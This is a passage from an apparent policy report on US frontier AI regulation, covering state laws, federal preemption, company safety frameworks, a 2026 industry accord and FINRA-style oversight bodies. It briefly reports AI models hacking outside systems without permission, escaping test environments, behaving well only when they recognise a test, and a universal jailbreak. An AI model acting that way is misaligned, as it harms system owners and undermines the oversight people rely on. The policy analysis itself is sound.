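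Amodei's position has become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required little more than disclosure. By June 2026 Amodei was comparing frontier models to aeroplanes and calling for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block a dangerous training run.

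The most unusual part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory uses a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The delay is meant to give people time to study each generation. If Kestrel made Halden's researchers several times as productive, its successor might otherwise arrive before anyone had understood Kestrel. Other work could continue during the delay, since Amodei opposes a general pause.

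| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, within minimum requirements from Commerce | Independent auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest firms | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Homeland Security, by audit or inspection | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit |
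| Beier and MacCarthy | A technical agency such as NIST | Approved independent auditors | A licensing body | None described |
| ARI | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps later with accredited private ones | Named senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | The government must go to court; ordinary appeals follow |
| OpenAI | Developers, with common standards from CAISI | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | Nobody outside the company | Not needed |
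| Amodei, November 2026 | Federal law, which would make risk assessments compulsory | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the laboratories | The government, for dangerous training | Anthropic has asked for a fair and open procedure in statute |

Senators' views range even more widely. In September, John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, said of frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). That put him at odds with Trump, but the remark is too general to show how he would answer any of the questions in the table. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go much further than any plan in the table. He wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan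 Caucus* (2026).

### What the states already require

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has debated the issue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest developers to assess the risk of catastrophe, take steps to reduce it, and publish a safety framework that explains how. CSIS compared the laws and found that their details differ. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. California's law protects employees who report dangers, but New York's does not. Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit every year.

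ARI points out that the state laws do not guarantee that a developer's framework is good. None of the three laws includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

There is little evidence yet of how well these laws work when a state enforces them. California's November suit against OpenAI is the most prominent state case against a frontier developer, but its main accusations do not require a law on frontier AI.

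### Preemption

The federal government began trying to displace state AI laws before these three existed. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of Trump's main budget bill, but dropped it. That July the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended limiting AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states and outlined restrictions on federal funds for those with "onerous AI laws".

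An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute covers frontier safety. The White House seems to have recognised this, because in March 2026 it asked Congress for a law that would preempt "cumbersome" state rules. This weakens Trump's claim that existing powers are enough. Those powers may frighten a company, but they cannot create the single national rulebook that his administration wants.

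A good argument for such a rulebook is that Kestrel would be the same model in Chicago and Los Angeles, and its worst effects could cross any border. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism." It says the states have tested the rules, and Congress should now adopt the core rules they share and preempt state laws on the same risks.

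On frontier safety, though, the patchwork is less of a burden than its critics suggest. The three laws overlap heavily and apply to a few very rich companies, which can afford to track different reporting deadlines. The burden would become more serious if a dozen states passed conflicting audit rules.

The proposals differ in how much state law they would displace:

- The Great American AI Act draft contained a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
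- The FRONTIER Act's clause has no end date. It covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and leaves alone general laws, the protection of children and rules for people who use AI.
- Beier and MacCarthy would preempt state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity, and leave consumer protection, privacy and injury claims to the states.
- ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state rule only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still demand more.

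The FRONTIER Act should be clearer about whether it covers existing state laws. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might question whether a duty that dates from 2025 is new. The sponsors meant to include existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names all three as targets.

The timing could cause a worse problem. The bill doesn't delay preemption, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. As written, a company could spend much of that year with no state or federal duty to have one. One sentence keeping state law in force until the federal duties begin would fix this.

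### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by imposing costs that only the largest can afford. Amodei runs one of those companies and has proposed rules for all its competitors. Terry (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

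The suspicion is reasonable, but a bill's thresholds are a better guide to whom it would burden than its supporters' motives. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would deal only with companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and the Kill Switch Act would apply only to those with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model would have no new duties under either bill. The company most likely to suffer is a mid-sized one with a billion dollars of investment and little revenue, which would have to pay for audits whose cost OpenAI would hardly notice.

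Amodei's waiting period doesn't fit the charge very well, since it would restrain whichever laboratory was ahead and give the others time to catch up. A critic could answer that Altman and Musk also supported a slower pace in September, and that an agreement among the leading laboratories to slow down might benefit them all.

Experience in the states suggests a different kind of capture, in which Congress is more likely to pass a law that asks too little of the leading companies than one that crushes their competitors. California's SB 1047 drew strong opposition from industry before Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce resistance, and California legislators removed it from SB 53. CSIS found that the strictest bills had failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. The leading companies'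 support for preemption adds to the risk, because a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones.

None of this favours leaving the matter to the President, because the largest developers also had a say in the White House's unpublished framework. Lobbyists would try to influence a statute too, but journalists and smaller companies could read each version of the bill and object.

### Rules that lock in today's technology

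A second objection is that Congress would base the law on the AI of 2026, and the law would be very hard to amend. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, for example, reuse the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Beier and MacCarthy consider such thresholds arbitrary. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold could be as dangerous as today's best models.

The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because the Under Secretary could raise its thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. Officials could therefore exempt harmless models but not bring a dangerous small one under the law. The drafters may have wanted to reassure start-ups. But if a more efficient training method produced a model with Kestrel's abilities using a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another act to cover it.

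Other drafters found better solutions. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security update the act's definitions every year. ARI would have the regulator adjust its threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what a model can do. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But ARI would also bar standards from ever allowing lower safety margins than before, which could make it hard to drop a requirement that turned out to be useless.

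A well-written statute would therefore specify who decides, what harm they must prevent and how a company can appeal, and leave the tests to rules that officials can revise. After *Loper Bright* and the major questions cases, Congress would have to state clearly that it was giving officials the power to write those rules. This approach would reduce the risk of lock-in but not remove it, because Congress would still have to guess who will be building dangerous models. If small groups can build them in 2030, a law aimed at five rich companies will not cover those groups.

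### Prospects after the November elections

In September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a President opposed to regulation. The elections of 3 November changed the situation in Congress, though not the President's opposition. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

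Public opinion is on their side. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans said the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Members of Congress should be careful with such figures, because almost anybody can support guardrails in general, and the answers do not show whether voters would accept a slower economy or the loss of their own state's law.

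Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Thune's opinion will matter even after he stops leading the majority. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push members towards a light-touch law, which he would welcome. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

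The obvious bargain would give Trump preemption of state laws in return for compulsory audits and a power to stop dangerous models, but it would be hard to reach. Many Democrats will not want to give up the laws of California, New York and Illinois for a weaker federal one, and Trump may see no need to make concessions for something he is also seeking in court. The hardest clause to agree on would be the one that makes emergency orders the government's only means of restricting a model, because Trump would have to give up some of his own power. For people alarmed by the June shutdown, that clause is one of the best reasons to pass a law at all.

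## The case for letting the companies set their own rules

While Congress argues over who should write the standard for frontier models, developers have been following their own. State laws require them to publish safety frameworks, but some companies had been doing so for more than two years before California's law took effect. Supporters of self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and enforce them, if at all, among themselves, think companies should go first because the people who build the models learn what can go wrong. The law can then follow if needed.

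Few people defend pure self-regulation. Trump came close on 29 September 2026, when he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart President. The two statements are compatible if companies write the rules and the President goes after misuse. The heads of the leading laboratories want more regulation than that, and by July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for it. Constantin reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

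### What the companies know and what they could lose

Halden's engineers see Kestrel months before anyone else. They know what data went into it, which of its refusals are easy to bypass, and how it behaved in tests that outsiders may never hear about. Trump made a similar but less specific point in September. Duball quotes him as saying that the models are "very complex" and that it is very hard for somebody to get into them.

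Outsiders have been able to test frontier models despite their complexity. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four laboratories for a month in the spring of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. Both examples come from *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). Complexity is therefore a better reason to give outside testers more time and access than to do without them. Insiders also don't always notice their own failures. OpenAI, for example, said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

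A company can also change a rule in a day. If Halden finds on Monday that Kestrel behaves well only because it has learned to recognise a test, the company can switch to a different test on Tuesday. An agency would usually have to publish a proposal and wait for comments first.

Official rules written early may also lock in the wrong tests. If Congress had written detailed tests in 2023, it would probably have designed them for chatbots that answer questions, and they might have missed agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company. Private auditing is already adapting to agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service, from the American accountants' professional body AICPA and its partner AIUC, that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require an annual audit.

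The same freedom lets a company drop a rule quickly. In 2023 OpenAI's first framework listed persuasion among the dangers it would track, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and left it to other policies. The change may have been sensible, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

Supporters also point out that a developer has a lot to lose. A bank that suffers a break-in because of Kestrel will stop buying from Halden, and other banks may too. Investors also pay attention to these risks. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reports both in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of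 accelerating ambition*.

Insurers also have money at stake. They expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over AI wrongdoing, according to *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026). They can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But this pressure depends on public law, because insurers will worry about claims only if courts are willing to hold developers liable.

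A company's fear of loss also protects the public least against the worst disasters. Suppose Halden is worth $20 billion and Kestrel causes $500 billion of damage. Halden's shareholders can lose their $20 billion, and other people bear nearly all the rest. Fear of loss gives Halden good reason to prevent a data leak that would drive away a large customer, but much less reason than society has to prevent a catastrophe that does far more damage than the company is worth.

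### How a safety framework works

Companies began to cooperate on these rules in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they were founding an industry body to share safety research and best practices (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The first frameworks followed that September.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks. The signatories listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. Voluntary rules can cover foreign companies like these, whereas Congress would have difficulty imposing a testing regime on a laboratory in Beijing. The American debate tends to overlook this advantage. Four more companies joined later, and by December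 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, shows how one works. If Halden adopted the same rules, Kestrel would go through these steps:

1. Threshold. Halden decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in the weapons area if it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
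2. Test. Staff run automated tests on Kestrel. If the results suggest that it may have crossed a threshold, experts examine it more closely. Staff set out the findings in a report on its capabilities.
3. Protection. If Kestrel is High, Halden needs adequate safeguards before release, such as reliable refusals, monitoring of users and strong security for the model's weights. If it is Critical, Halden needs safeguards during development as well. A second report explains how well the protections work.
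4. Sign-off. An internal group of senior staff reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, takes the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.
5. Failure. If the protections for a High model are inadequate, Halden has to improve them or hold the model back. If Kestrel is Critical and Halden has not yet worked out what adequate protection would be, it has to stop developing the model further.

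These rules let a company sell a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are adequate. Kestrel could be better at hacking than anyone in the world and still go on sale, provided that Halden's executives accepted the evidence that its safeguards would hold. The decision therefore depends mostly on what counts as "adequate", and everyone who judges that works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI's rules also let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

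### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos

The best example of a company holding back without being forced to is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. In April 2026, Gadinis writes, the company concluded that Mythos, its most capable model, was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to a small group of partners that defend computer systems, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good tool.

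Anthropic gave up general sales of its best product while it was competing with OpenAI and Google for the same customers, though no published rule required it to. Trump did not sign Executive Order 14409 until June, and the California law left the decision on release to the developer. The government later adopted Anthropic's solution in outline, since the "trusted partners" in Trump's order would receive a model early for much the same purpose.

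The decision also had commercial benefits, because a company that announces its model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable the model is. That is a fair reason to question the company's motive, but the restriction was no less useful to the organisations that had time to repair their systems. If self-interest sometimes leads a company to be careful, that is one argument for self-regulation.

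The example is narrow, however. Anthropic alone controlled access to Mythos for only about two months, until the export directive of 12 June. It widened access in July, after the federal government had signed off. One cautious company's decision to restrict a model is also little evidence of what a less cautious one would do. If Halden had trained a model as dangerous as Mythos that April, no federal rule would have stopped it from selling the model to everyone the next day. If it had, Anthropic's partners would have lost the head start that the restriction was meant to give them.

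### Microsoft's case-by-case review

Thresholds work best for dangers that a framework's writers can describe in advance. Microsoft has a different method for uses that nobody listed. A committee of senior executives writes the company's Responsible AI Standard, and an Office of Responsible AI enforces it through staff in every engineering team. A project that raises unusual concerns can go to a Sensitive Uses review, which decides individual cases with the help of earlier decisions. Hard cases can go up to the chief executive, and a board committee oversees the system.

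This is roughly how judges develop the common law. Suppose Halden's reviewers let a hospital use Kestrel to summarise patients' records, but not to change prescriptions without a doctor's approval. When a clinic later asks for something in between, the reviewers can compare it with the two earlier cases and explain which it resembles more, even if they hadn't foreseen the request.

Gadinis reports that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year. In one, the company refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. That refusal is good evidence that the reviewers can turn down business. The case count is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure how many projects they stopped or changed.

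Precedent is also less useful when outsiders cannot read it. A court publishes its reasons, so a losing party can argue that the judge treated a similar case differently. Halden's customers and competitors could do the same only if Halden published its decisions. The method would also be a poor substitute for a framework at the frontier, because the review covers how a customer will use a system, and a model like Kestrel may be dangerous before it has any customers.

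### The argument that law copies company practice

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley who has written a book on how corporations govern themselves, uses these cases to argue more broadly that the debate wrongly assumes governance begins when government acts. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, it consulted more than thirty outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights, and their advice affected the release. Companies later added safety frameworks, outside tests, and system cards, which describe a model's limits and failures. By his account, the European Union then copied the companies' regime "almost intact" in its AI Act.

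That claim is too strong for the European law as a whole. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than two years before the first frontier safety frameworks, and took much of its structure from existing product safety law. The claim is more accurate for the rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, which European legislators added later.

American experience supports Gadinis better, since all three state laws on frontier AI require a safety framework, a kind of document that companies invented.

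Some people could conclude from this history that companies should go first, because they work out which safeguards are practical and legislators can then extend those to everyone. Others could conclude that legislators copied the companies because the companies had successfully opposed anything stricter, such as compulsory outside evaluation in New York. The order of events shows that company rules influence the law, but not that they are strict enough.

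A period of self-regulation may be useful even to people who want a statute. Without the companies' frameworks of 2023 to 2025, the drafters of the FRONTIER Act would have had to guess what a developer can measure. But a company that expects its own rules to become law has a reason to write rules it can easily meet.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The companies' rules came together in a single document on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it at the White House with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All six companies made the same promises, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

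- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
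- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone who runs or checks the controls, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would carry them out even if the law didn't require it.

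The promise about hacking was a response to recent events. Mascellino noted that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude entering outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

The accord does more to check a company's controls than to set the standard for them or stop a model. An auditor could confirm that Halden's controls work as Halden intended, even if they were too weak. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must delay a release. If an auditor found a serious fault in Kestrel, Halden's board committee would be responsible for getting it fixed, but no outsider could use the accord to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

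Desai also found that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the independent assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Halden could hire the firm that helped design its controls, ask it to examine only the parts that work well, and still keep the same promise as a competitor that paid for a thorough review by a firm with no ties to it. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. But she is right about the problem, and the remedies she suggests are common in auditing: minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and outside review of the assessors.

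A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord, but a breach could still have legal consequences. If Halden told customers that an independent auditor had approved Kestrel's controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and investors who bought shares because of it might sue. But if Halden simply announced that it was leaving the accord, it is hard to see what legal claim anyone could bring against it.

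David Sacks, Trump's adviser, seemed more satisfied with the accord than two of the executives who signed it. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing they would ever do.

The qualified support that Londono gave the accord at the Cato Institute is consistent with Cato's complaint about disguised licensing. If developers helped write a standard, they could read it and would not have to guess what an official wants. The accord does not yet provide such a standard, and it does not stop the government from holding back a model that has passed every audit.

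In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" for developing AI responsibly, after two months of negotiation that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as the latest in a series of pledges. Even if these promises are well designed, companies may not keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

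### Whose interest a company serves

Self-regulation asks a company to weigh the public interest fairly against its own. This difficulty underlies Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings commentary on how to make sure that AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest. Suppose Halden's executives think there is a one per cent chance that Kestrel will help someone to start an epidemic. If they release it, Halden gets the revenue while millions of strangers bear most of the risk. Waiting three months would mostly benefit those strangers, but Halden would bear the whole cost. Even honest executives in that position may judge the evidence for release to be stronger than it is.

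On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Supporters of self-regulation say companies have the advantage of staff who can see the dangers. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff did see the danger, but the company did not act on what they knew.

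Gadinis replies that a public regulator has interests too. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An official in charge of AI safety would serve a President who can fire him at will and who may want to win an election, stay ahead of China or punish a critic. Judge Lin has already found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

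The reply shows that moving the decision to Washington does not remove self-interest from it, but not that the two kinds of self-interest are equally hard to control. Congress can require an official to publish reasons and let a judge review them, whereas an outsider who thinks Halden's board made a bad decision about Kestrel usually has no right to see the board's reasons. But Lutnick gave no public explanation for the export directive either, and a regulator who can act that way is little improvement on a company.

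Gadinis also doesn't think that companies should check themselves. He points to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to check the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Gadinis concludes that internal structures are not credible unless someone outside inspects them. He wants independent auditors to inspect them against a written standard set by a board that neither the companies nor the White House controls.

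## Arrangements that split the work between government and private bodies

Gadinis's plan splits the work between a private standards board and outside auditors. Other proposals split it differently, and most copy arrangements from an industry that has tried something similar, such as stockbroking or accounting. Those industries have decades of experience to learn from, including some expensive failures.

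### FINRA and the Treasury's plan

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator of the securities markets, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal (2026). AI companies would help set the standards, as would Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not reviewed it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run or who would fund it.

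It is not even certain whom the body would report to. Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. Later that month, Trump said Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his "AI czar" (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). By early December, nobody had announced a decision on the plan.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a public regulator's supervision. FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot* describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that is funded by its members' fees and is not part of the government. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that its authority comes from Congress, through the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Most brokers cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, whereas Halden could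 leave the September accord at any time.

The SEC can approve, reject or rewrite FINRA's rules. It also examines FINRA itself and hears appeals from members, who can then go to federal court. FINRA's board has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from inside it (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). The outside governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker (FINRA, *Serving Investors and Members*, 2024). FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Over the five years covered by its *Key Statistics*, it each year expelled one to seven firms and barred 178 to 269 people.

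Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in July. The leading AI companies would pay for it, but its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, they could become compulsory for any model on the American market. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, supported the proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the plan needed a precise roadmap from voluntary to compulsory testing.

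Thomas, who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, argues that only an act of Congress can make membership mandatory and give the body's rules legal force. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the President could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that follow the resulting standards.

Thomas also proposes a useful remedy for a private body that writes one weak set of rules and stops. The public supervisor could set a deadline for the body to write a rule on a specific subject, such as how developers protect their model weights. If the response was inadequate, the supervisor would write the rule itself.

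FINRA's record gives reasons for caution, several of which Kahn collects. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

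An AI version could be more exposed to this problem. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so most have little effect on its budget. An AI body might have only six, and one angry member could threaten a large part of its income. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, concludes from the financial system that such bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

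Public supervision can also grow until little self-regulation remains. According to a Cato Institute commentary, William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change the exchanges' rules and write its own. The Constitution also leads to more supervision, because Congress can give a private body coercive power only if public officials keep the final authority. But every extra review by officials reduces the speed and flexibility that were the reason for using a private body.

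Courts are still working out how much government review a private regulator's decisions need. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules to match the ruling. A district court later dismissed Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's authority, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

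Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, still considers FINRA unconstitutional. He argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and that FINRA's are not. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has filed a brief making this argument in another case. Thomas likes the private board because a President could not dismiss its members. The courts have mostly sided with FINRA, but blocking a frontier model could cost a company billions of dollars, so a court would probably want a public official to review that decision at least as promptly as an expulsion from FINRA.

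### An independent standards board

Gadinis prefers the example of accounting. Accountants' professional bodies founded an international committee in London in 1973 to write common standards, and he says it was "a club" for roughly its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters separated from the industry that paid for them. Board members began working full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.

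In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over the standards it wrote. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The United States relies on its own private board with a similar design.

An AI board of this kind would set the requirements Halden must meet before releasing Kestrel, and outside auditors would check that it had met them. The board itself could not stop a release. Companies follow accounting standards because regulators reject accounts that ignore them, so an AI board would need similar backing from a regulator. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no such regulator to satisfy. The accounting club also went a long time without reforming itself.

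Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. The American accounting standards board had been independent of the profession since 1973, but that did not help, because the audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and creating a new body to inspect audit firms. Even a very good standard for Kestrel would therefore need someone to oversee the auditors.

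### California's registered verifiers

California has begun to deal with that problem. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or drop a verifier, considering conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

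The second law is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor cannot seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Gadinis wrote in September that California had "registered the inspectors", but the registration requirement was still more than two years from taking effect.

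SB 813 does not require Halden to hire a verifier, and it gives nobody the power to stop Kestrel. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". But if someone sues over harm that Kestrel caused, the judge can consider that Halden had an audit, though the audit does not settle the case.

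That is a sensible rule, because if a good audit gave immunity, Halden would have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient verifier in the state. Bessent took a similar position on the federal government, saying in September that it would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity…*).

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Officials would set the outcome they want, such as a ceiling on the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The private regulators would write the rules for achieving it, competing to find the best approach, and officials would withdraw the licence of any that failed. If Halden thought one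 regulator's tests were slow and inaccurate, it could switch to another.

Halden could also switch to a laxer regulator. Officials are supposed to prevent this by measuring each regulator's results, but catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful measure. A city can compare two restaurant inspectors by counting cases of food poisoning. If two AI regulators have each gone three years without a disaster, officials have learned very little about which would have prevented one. They would need a substitute, such as giving both regulators a model with a planted fault and seeing which finds it.

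The Cato Institute's commentary suggests a related scheme with several small versions of FINRA, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. Evaluators of hacking risks might answer to CISA, and evaluators of biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Private bodies would do the testing and auditing, but a public agency would have to issue any order that kept a model off the market, or review it before it took effect.

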